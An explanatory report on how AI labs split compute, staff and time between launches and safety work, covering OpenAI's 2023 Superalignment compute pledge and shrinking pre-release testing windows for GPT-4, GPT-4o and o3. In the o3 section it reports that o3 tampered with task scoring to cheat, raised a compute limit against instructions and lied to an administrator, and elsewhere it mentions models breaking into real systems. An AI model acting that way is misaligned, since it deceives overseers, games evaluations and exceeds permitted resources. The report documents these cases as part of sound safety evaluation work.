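# Product launches and safety work at AI labs: competition for compute, staff and time, and how outsiders can check

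## What launches and safety work compete for

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They release new models several times a year. They also do safety work, which is research, testing, safeguards and monitoring designed to make models less likely to cause harm. Such harms include a customer using a model to help build a weapon and a model acting against its developers' intentions.

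Launches and safety work draw on the same computing capacity, skilled staff and time. Labs face strong pressure to launch. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported for Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, and that they face pressure to keep offering better models to justify those prices. Safety also has some commercial value, since a lab may be liable for damage its product does. But that liability arises later and may never arise at all, while a rival's launch takes customers immediately.

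### Three uses of the same chips

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Labs measure it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or by what they spend on it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety work. Serving customers means running a trained model (called inference) on the tasks people pay for, such as coding. Capability research develops stronger models and looks for better ways to build them. Safety work makes those models less likely to cause harm.

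Capability research includes much more than the final training run for a new model. The research group Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Frontier labs have many plausible ideas and spend heavily on experiments to learn which ones work at scale.

Chip time can't be stored, so an hour used to serve customers is no longer available for safety research. In the registration statement it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", as quoted by Gan, meaning that the same chips can be used for research, building new models, serving customers or the company's own needs. Anthropic also says there that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. This shortage matters as much as the shared pool, because a lab with spare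 chips could give its safety researchers more compute without taking any from other work.

Chips can't always move freely between uses. Anthropic also warns investors that it may end up holding dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. And the uses may not compete for chips hour by hour. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, the compute researcher Lennart Heim described an ongoing internal competition at the leading companies, and wondered whether they run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected that each research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use all of it. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, the competition happens earlier, when managers set the budgets.

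Labs divide their compute differently, and the split changes from year to year. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic put in about 60 percent in 2025. Gan also calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest covers research, model development, internal use and free users, and includes some safety work. A launch therefore competes with safety work well before any customer uses the product, and the research leading up to it probably takes more chips than serving customers does.

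### From trained model to release

Before a model becomes a product, it goes through pre-training, where it learns general patterns from a very large body of text and other data, and then post-training, which refines it. Safety and capability are hard to separate in post-training because, as Epoch AI points out, it can improve a model's reasoning and also stop the model from complying with malicious requests. During training, the lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment.

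Most safety testing happens between post-training and launch. The lab's own staff, and sometimes external organisations, test a checkpoint for dangerous abilities and for bad conduct such as deceiving users. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had pre-release checkpoints attack simulated computer networks, with a budget of 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) for each attempt. Tests on that scale need computing power as well as time. The results go to the post-training staff, who may be able to fix the problems found. Managers also use them to decide which safeguards the model needs under the lab's safety framework, its published policy on which protections each dangerous capability requires. The lab then publishes a system card, a document reporting its tests and safeguards, and opens the model to customers.

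Labs use their own models internally, often before customers get them, and a model writing code inside the company can do damage there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate review before internal deployment. If a lab's staff use a model for two months before the lab tests it, even thorough testing before launch comes too late to catch risks during those months.

When a launch date is fixed, a delay in training leaves less time for testing, which happens after training and before launch. For example, a lab might plan six weeks of tests before a launch on 1 June. If training finishes two weeks late and the launch date doesn't change, testers have four weeks.

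Late findings are the worse problem. Testers might discover in week three that the model will help with a dangerous request if the user phrases it as fiction. More post-training may fix this, but it produces a new checkpoint, for which the earlier results may not hold. If the lab can't delay the launch to repeat the tests, it can rely on the old results, put a filter around the model instead of changing it, or restrict who gets access at first. It can also start testing earlier to gain time, but then it tests an unfinished checkpoint that it won't release. Labs with fixed launch dates tend to drop slow methods, such as trials with human volunteers, altogether.

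According to Gan, Anthropic says in its registration statement that it has delayed some releases, and initially restricted access to some models, so that its safeguards would keep up with what the models could do. The important question about any particular release is whether the testers could have moved its date, but outsiders can rarely tell this from a finished launch.

### How launches draw on staff

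A launch needs people who understand the new model, and many of them are researchers with other projects. A researcher who studies deception in models, for example, is an obvious person to run the deception tests, explain an odd result to management and draft that part of the system card. This is all safety work, but it is for the model about to ship, and it delays research that might make models safer two years from now. The lab's count of safety staff doesn't change when this happens, which is one reason to treat such counts with care.

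Public evidence of how much staff time launches absorb is scarce. The closest documented case involves incidents rather than launches. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in notable ways, including breaking into real computer systems, and somebody had to work out why. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less.

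Lindsey presents this as a deliberate choice, and the reasons are good. Even so, urgent work displaced long-term research in a group that cannot do both at full strength. A launch could plausibly have the same effect, though Lindsey does not say that one did.

### Kinds of safety work and what they use

Anthropic's teams show roughly what the field covers. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, its alignment researchers build methods and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and test whether it stays that way. Anthropic's *Research* page also lists the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the extent of their abilities, and the interpretability team. Safety work outside research includes safeguards, such as classifiers (smaller models that screen conversations for misuse), and monitoring what models do once they are in use.

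Different kinds of safety work need very different mixes of people and chips. Interpretability may need many researchers but relatively few chips, because much of the work is developing tools to study existing models and interpreting the results. Training a model to behave well takes researchers and time on chips that capability researchers also want. Evaluations need both people and chips in bursts, usually just before a release.

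Monitoring is at the other extreme, with models doing nearly all of the reading. The figures here come from IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on data that Anthropic published. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in August 2026. One automated system checks actions before they happen, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

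The mix of staff and compute can also change within a single task. Anthropic used to rely partly on a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards and drew hundreds of participants. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that would match or beat their combined efforts at defeating its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it declared the goal met in October with an automated system, so compute now does a large part of the work that people did.

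This is why no single measure captures a lab's safety effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute does not directly represent the overall effort. That is true, but it is also a convenient argument for a lab with a small share. An increase in safety compute can mislead too. A lab that replaces a hundred human reviewers with an automated monitor will report more safety compute and fewer safety staff, but neither change shows whether the lab catches more problems.

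### What a lab can claim, and what the claim must specify

Labs describe their safety effort mainly as a share of compute or money, the number of staff, or the length of testing. Each figure is meaningful only with a total, a time period and a definition of what it measures.

Claims about a share of compute omit the total more often than any other detail. A lab's total compute is much larger than its research compute. Even "all compute" is ambiguous, because cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also run the labs' models for their own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), whether those chips are counted may change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25 percent. Chips also differ in speed, so anyone adding them up must convert them to a common unit.

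Measuring compute by spending gives yet another result. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data centre capacity at the end of that year at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. Any of these would make a share of spending differ from a share of chip-hours.

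The period a figure covers matters just as much. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, while Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent covers research compute in a single week (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). A reader can learn almost nothing from comparing the two. The figures also depend on which work counts as safety, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider that boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

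A safety headcount needs a date, a total to compare it with (all employees, or only researchers) and a rule for who counts. Including or excluding security engineers, policy staff, content moderators, contractors or people who split their time can each double or halve the figure. Headcounts are also a weaker measure of research capacity than they were, because AI now does part of the research. IT之家 reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Ten researchers with a large allowance of compute may now get more done than thirty without one.

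The useful figure for testing is the testing window, the time between testers' first access to a model and its release. "Three months of testing" could mean that testers had the final model for three months, or that they had early checkpoints for three months and then the final model for four days. Readers also need to know who did the testing, how many hours they spent, and whether the model's safeguards were on or off. The lab should report when testing began and ended, since it can launch a model while some tests are still running.

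An invented example shows how far the choices can stretch a true statement. Suppose a lab has 10 million chip-hours in one week and uses them like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Answering customers | 4.6 |
| Classifiers that screen customers' requests | 0.6 |
| Capability research | 3.6 |
| Post-training that makes the model both safer and more useful | 0.4 |
| Safety research with no evident benefit to capability | 0.2 |
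| Idle | 0.6 |

The lab could truthfully report that safety research took 2 percent of its compute that week (0.2 out of 10). For the same week, it could also truthfully report that safety work took 25 percent of the compute it had in use for anything other than answering customers. To get the second figure, it would add the classifiers and the post-training to the safety research, for a total of 1.2, and divide by 4.8, the total without customers and idle chips. The broader definition multiplies the share by six, and the smaller total roughly doubles it again.

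Counting the post-training as safety work is the most contestable step, because post-training also makes the model considerably more capable. But counting the classifiers also makes a large difference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which safeguard classifiers take 4 percent of a lab's compute and research with little benefit to capability takes another 4 percent. Including the classifiers would double that lab's safety share from 4 to 8 percent.

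### A ladder of evidence

Outsiders rarely see the records behind such figures, so they have to consider who is making the claim, what that person could have known, and what that person would risk by making a false statement. Five kinds of evidence come up repeatedly, and they can be roughly ranked from weak to strong.

Company statements rank lowest as evidence. A lab knows its own business best, but it chooses which figures to publish and how to define them, and it usually faces few consequences for choosing flattering ones. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, acknowledges the problem in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), writing of its progress towards its charter that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

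Anonymous insiders are better sources because they can contradict the official account. The industry insiders who told Mills that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety had little reason to flatter their employers. But readers cannot tell how senior such sources are, what they saw or whether they have a quarrel with a colleague, so several who agree independently are much stronger evidence than one.

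Named former staff put their reputations behind what they say, and others can check whether they were in a position to know. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he does not believe AI can be safely scaled. His account of OpenAI carries more weight for the years he worked there than for the present, although he says that current employees at AI companies still invite him to speak. Former staff may also have left because of strong views, which is a reason to separate what they witnessed from what they predict.

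Companies have a stronger reason to be accurate in a registration statement, because a material misstatement can lead to lawsuits from investors and action by the regulator. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the US securities regulator has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. A filing can also omit the figure an outsider wants. Anthropic tells investors that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", as Gan quotes it, so investors have an upper limit on the share of compute used for customers but no figure for the share used for safety.

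The strongest evidence is an independent check with access to records. Compute is easier to check this way than most of what a lab does. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Counting chips is easier than finding out what ran on them, which requires the lab's internal logs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But Mills reports concern about close ties between some evaluators and the industry, and about the funders they share. An outside check is therefore stronger evidence when the evaluator discloses who pays for it, which records it saw and whether the lab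 could veto what it published.

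## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment and promised 20 percent of its compute to the problem the team would work on. Within a year the team no longer existed, and people familiar with its work said it had never received anything close to that amount. It is hard to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never made clear which compute the 20 percent was a share of, who would get it, or when.

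### The announcement

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, argued that existing methods would fail for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Those methods rely on human supervision, and people can't reliably supervise such a system. Sutskever and Leike thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and set themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

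The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. To get there, the team would use AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, and would automate the search for bad behaviour in models and for signs of trouble in their inner workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. This work takes a lot of compute, so the pledge mattered more to this team than it would have to a group writing policy.

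OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. In one sentence of the opening summary, it introduces the new team and its leaders and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises the same 20 percent of its secured compute, this time "over the next four years", to the problem of aligning superintelligence. There it calls the team its main bet in basic research but adds that "we expect many teams to contribute". It also says the team's work is in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

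Few readers in 2023 dwelt on "secured to date". The South China Morning Post told its readers that the effort would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The announcement was also a job advertisement, and a fifth of a leading lab's compute is an attractive offer to a researcher choosing where to work. (It has nothing to do with the compute overhead of about 20 percent that OpenAI attributed to new safety monitoring in August 2026, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported.)

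### The refused requests

Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said OpenAI never set the promised compute aside. By their account, the team drew its chips from the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and its allocation never came close to 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

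Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between the quarterly budget meetings. Managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

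The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But one source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute began. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. Altman came back after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work at the company. The team had lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share of compute. Five sources said the problems got worse after these events, while another said they had been there from the start.

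Both accounts could be true, but the timing of the refusals matters for explaining them. If they came mainly after November, internal politics explains a good part of them, and the team might have done better with a stronger advocate. If managers were already refusing requests while the chief scientist co-led the team, even a senior sponsor and a public promise weren't enough to secure the chips. Neither account establishes where the chips went instead. Some may have gone to products, but capability research is at least as likely, since it takes so much of a lab's compute.

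### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned within days. On 17 May, Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts, reported the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that they had finally reached a breaking point. In recent years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

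Of the team's two leaders, only Leike publicly blamed a shortage of compute. Sutskever wrote in a much warmer farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) that was safe and beneficial.

OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and said the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, their reply put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future, more powerful ones safe. That approach to safety research is defensible, but it shifts away from the work OpenAI had promised the compute for and towards the testing a launch needs.

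Leike's testimony is good evidence that the team was short of compute, because he ran it and complained under his own name. But he was also arguing for his own team, most research leads would like more compute than they get, and he gave no figure. Kahn's sources went further, even though OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. (Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it.) Still, all of these sources are anonymous, and they gave Kahn only an upper limit on the team's compute.

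### OpenAI's later reading

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that in July 2023 it had promised to devote at least 20 percent of the computing power it "had secured" to AI safety over several years. It said that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team, and that it continued to uphold it. Altman made the same point publicly. OpenAI did not state in its reply how much compute had been used so far.

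Critics objected that OpenAI was changing the promise after the fact. The announcement's summary had mentioned the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, and people in and around the company had understood the compute to be for Superalignment.

OpenAI has the stronger argument on this narrow point. The longer version of its promise commits the compute to a problem rather than to a particular team, and in the next sentence OpenAI says that other teams would contribute. It would have kept its word if it had given 5 percent to Superalignment and another 15 percent to other groups working on superintelligence.

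But the reply widened the pledge's purpose as well as its recipient. Superintelligence alignment is a small part of AI safety. A filter that stops ChatGPT from giving instructions for making a weapon is safety work, but it does little to help people supervise a machine much smarter than they are. In 2023, OpenAI itself had described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts on current models. If those existing efforts count, the company could have met part, conceivably all, of the pledge with work it was going to do anyway. The reply also replaced "four years" with "a multi-year period", which has no end date.

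The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, but OpenAI had promised only a share of what it had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's reply did not correct the mistake. It included the words "had secured", but a senator could easily have missed them.

### How much compute the wording promised

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

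Part of the confusion is between chips and chip time. Suppose a lab has secured 100 chips. If it gives a team 20 percent of the chips for four years, the team has 20 chips running throughout. If it gives the team 20 percent of one year's chip time, spread over four years, the team has the equivalent of five chips running. The first allocation is four times as large, although both are 20 percent of what the lab had secured.

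Growth makes a much bigger difference. Let C be the compute OpenAI used in the first year, and suppose its compute tripled every year. Over four years, it would use C + 3C + 9C + 27C, or 40C in total. The table compares three readings of the pledge and also gives each amount as a share of OpenAI's compute in that year. For now, "secured" is taken to mean the compute that was running at the start.

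| Year | OpenAI's compute | A fifth of all compute | A fifth of C every year | A fifth of C spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.2C (20%) | 0.2C (20%) | 0.05C (5%) |
| 2 | 3C | 0.6C (20%) | 0.2C (6.7%) | 0.05C (1.7%) |
| 3 | 9C | 1.8C (20%) | 0.2C (2.2%) | 0.05C (0.6%) |
| 4 | 27C | 5.4C (20%) | 0.2C (0.7%) | 0.05C (0.2%) |
| Total | 40C | 8C (20%) | 0.8C (2%) | 0.2C (0.5%) |

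A newspaper reader who expected a fifth of OpenAI's compute was expecting ten times the amount in the middle interpretation of the pledge and forty times the amount in the smallest.

Tripling is a fair assumption. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also says that OpenAI's compute spending tripled each year. If anything, tripling understates the growth in compute, and so overstates the pledge's share of it, because newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's processing capacity grew about fourfold a year. At that rate the four-year total is 85C, and the pledge is about 0.9 or 0.2 percent of it under the two smaller readings.

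Still, Leike was right that the original offer was not a small amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip of the period) at the end of 2023. A fifth of those is 20,000, or 800 for each of the 25 people on the team, though the July figure was probably lower. By the end of 2025, when OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the same 20,000 would have been about 1.2 percent of its compute.

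"Secured" could also make the promise larger. Labs rent most of their chips and sign contracts long before the chips arrive. If OpenAI counted chips it had contracted for but not yet received, the base was larger than what it was running in July 2023. If it had already contracted for everything it would use in the first two years, the base is 4C and a fifth of it is 0.8C, the same as the middle reading. If it had contracted for all four years, a fifth is 8C, which matches the newspaper reader's interpretation. Contracts covering all four years seem unlikely given how fast OpenAI went on to grow, but only someone with access to them could rule that out.

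On the smallest reading, OpenAI promised 0.2C in all. Nothing in the announcement stops it from providing no compute for three years and all 0.2C in the fourth, when that would be about 0.7 percent of the year's compute. The four years run until July 2027, so on this reading nobody can yet say that OpenAI has broken its promise. But late compute is worth much less to the research, because the team aimed to solve the problem by 2027.

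### Evidence from 2026

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos that OpenAI staff had compiled, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The investigation reported that the Superalignment team got 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

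How far short this falls depends on which total the 1 to 2 percent is a share of. If it is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it is well below even the slowest steady pace, 5 percent a year. But it may be a share of OpenAI's compute at the time, which was growing month by month. If that compute was tripling every year, OpenAI had about two and a half times as much in May 2024 as in July 2023, so 2 percent of the new total was about 5 percent of the old one. The team would then have reached the slowest pace just as OpenAI closed it down, but its average over the ten months would still have been below that pace, at about 3.3 percent at best.

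The figure fits what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier, but it may not be independent confirmation, since a limited number of people knew the team's budget and some of them may have talked to both publications. Even so, it is reasonable to conclude that the team received a small fraction of what nearly everyone thought OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's defence depends on how much compute other teams used for superintelligence alignment, which is still unknown.

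Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have produced the missing records. Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission, and a jury heard the case in spring 2026. Sutskever, who had co-led the Superalignment team, testified that it had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). That testimony doesn't show how much compute the team received. At his deposition in October 2025, lawyers concentrated on Altman's firing. When they asked why he had left OpenAI, he didn't mention compute and said he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

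The judge had also discouraged the subject. Before the jurors arrived, she told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," ABC News reported.

Brockman testified at the trial that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, as Epoch AI notes. A fifth of that is $10 billion. If spending also tripled in 2024 and 2025, it was about $1.9 billion in 2023. By this rough estimate, the middle reading of the pledge would cost OpenAI about $370 million in 2026, and the smallest about $90 million.

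### What a checkable pledge would have specified

OpenAI could have made a promise that outsiders could test. For example, it could have promised that, in every quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, research on aligning superintelligence would get at least 20 percent of the chip-hours on all the chips it was running. If that was more than the company could spare, it could have promised a fixed number of chips instead, such as 10,000 H100s until mid-2027. That would have sounded less impressive, but its meaning would have been clear.

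The quarter is a natural reporting period because OpenAI already budgeted by the quarter. The public learned of the shortfall from a resignation, but quarterly figures would have revealed it in the autumn of 2023, while Sutskever was still on the board and the team still had years of work ahead of it.

A checkable pledge would also need to name who gets the compute, such as one team or a list of projects, and say who would get it if the company reorganised. It should exclude safeguards for current products or state their share separately. Otherwise, the company could meet the pledge by using more compute to screen customers' requests.

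A fixed share could waste compute, because a team of 25 people may not have enough good experiments ready to keep thousands of chips busy. The pledge could deal with this by giving alignment researchers first claim on their 20 percent and letting other teams borrow whatever the researchers didn't need. Each quarter, OpenAI would then report the share used and the number of the researchers' requests it refused while part of the share was still unused. The second number should always be zero, but by the account of Kahn's sources it would not have been.

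Finally, someone outside the company would have to check the numbers. OpenAI may have good reasons to hide its total compute from competitors, but it could publish only the share and show the total to an auditor in confidence. The auditor would need the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, a way to confirm which jobs were alignment research, and the right to publish a shortfall without OpenAI's consent.

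## Testing time before release: GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024 its testers squeezed their main safety tests of GPT-4o into a week, and in April 2025 some o3 testers had only days. Testing got shorter, but by less than a direct comparison of these figures implies, because the six months covered everything OpenAI did to make GPT-4 safer, while the later figures cover only particular tests or testers.

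Testing time is easier for outsiders to track than compute, because release dates are public and some outside testers publish the date they got access. No law set a minimum testing time for any of these three models.

### GPT-4: about six months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The company said it spent more than six months of that time making the model safer. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to get harmful output from the model, and OpenAI used what they found to train it further.

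Outside testers had less opportunity to test GPT-4 than the full six months suggests. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. It worked with early versions, could not train them further for its tests, and did not have access to the version OpenAI released.

Some members of the public also used GPT-4 before its official release. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users, and in March it confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. This left five weeks less for testing before the model reached those users than before its official release.

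### GPT-4o: one week before a fixed launch

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in summer 2024, citing three anonymous sources, that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. It said testers did the evaluations in a week, despite complaints from employees. One of the sources said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

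A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking for the company, confirmed to the Post that testing had taken a single week. He admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" but said the week was long enough to complete the tests. His team had started dry runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time for its analysis. The critics and the company disagree about whether a week was enough, but because both say testing took a week, outsiders can be unusually confident of that.

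The representative also described a fallback plan, which he had agreed in April with Mira Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, because the testers could reject a model without arguing over the launch date. The plan is also good evidence that the May date was fixed, since it changed only which model OpenAI would launch, and neither side described a plan for launching later.

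OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some audio and image features to continue its safety work. She also promised that the company would give the process more time in future. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so a longer test might well have made no difference. They were dismayed because OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought. A lab that does this when it expects a model to pass could also do it when that expectation is wrong.

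The Post also quoted William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February 2024, so he was referring to earlier products.

### o3: days for some testers, 15 for METR

o3 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in text before it answers. On 11 April 2025, five days before its release, the Financial Times, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. Eight people familiar with the testing had spoken to the paper. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," and called the hurry reckless, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Sources also said that OpenAI wanted to release faster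 to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), published on the day of release, reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, worked on the models for 15 days. METR tested earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI shared some internal results to help METR interpret its own findings. This is consistent with the Financial Times report, since OpenAI could have given other testers less than a week.

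TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as writing that it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. METR expected o3 to score higher with more effort. Its main result, that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take about an hour and a half, is therefore best read as a minimum.

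Fifteen days was still enough for METR to catch o3 cheating. In about 1 percent of attempts, o3 tried to get a high score without doing the task properly. One task was to make software run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs o3 successfully tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that this might not be detectable in the model's output. Reliable detection will probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning, for which extra days of testing are a poor substitute.

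Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their users or developers don't share), also assessed o3. In one test, o3 had a limit of 100 credits of computing time and an instruction not to change it. It raised the limit to 500 and lied about it to an administrator. The o3 entry on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page covers what Apollo tested and found, but not how long Apollo had for testing or which checkpoint it used. OpenAI writes in the system card that outside assessors got early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but doesn't say when they got the final ones.

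METR's time with other OpenAI models before release did not steadily decline. METR got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025, and access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release that August.

### What a short window misses

A person who tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). A one-week or two-week test would have ended long before then.

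A simple model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and their chance of finding it each day, if they haven't already, stays the same. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60).

| Testing window | Chance of finding the ability |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% |
| 15 days | 22% |
| 60 days | 63% |
| 180 days | 95% |

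More testers can make up for fewer days. Four times as many people, if they never duplicated each other's work, would find the ability in 15 days on average, and they would have a 63 percent chance of finding it within a 15-day window. But some of the work has to happen in sequence, because testers need to see how a model fails before they can improve the next test. METR had this problem with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. Small changes to the scaffold raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities in the time it had.

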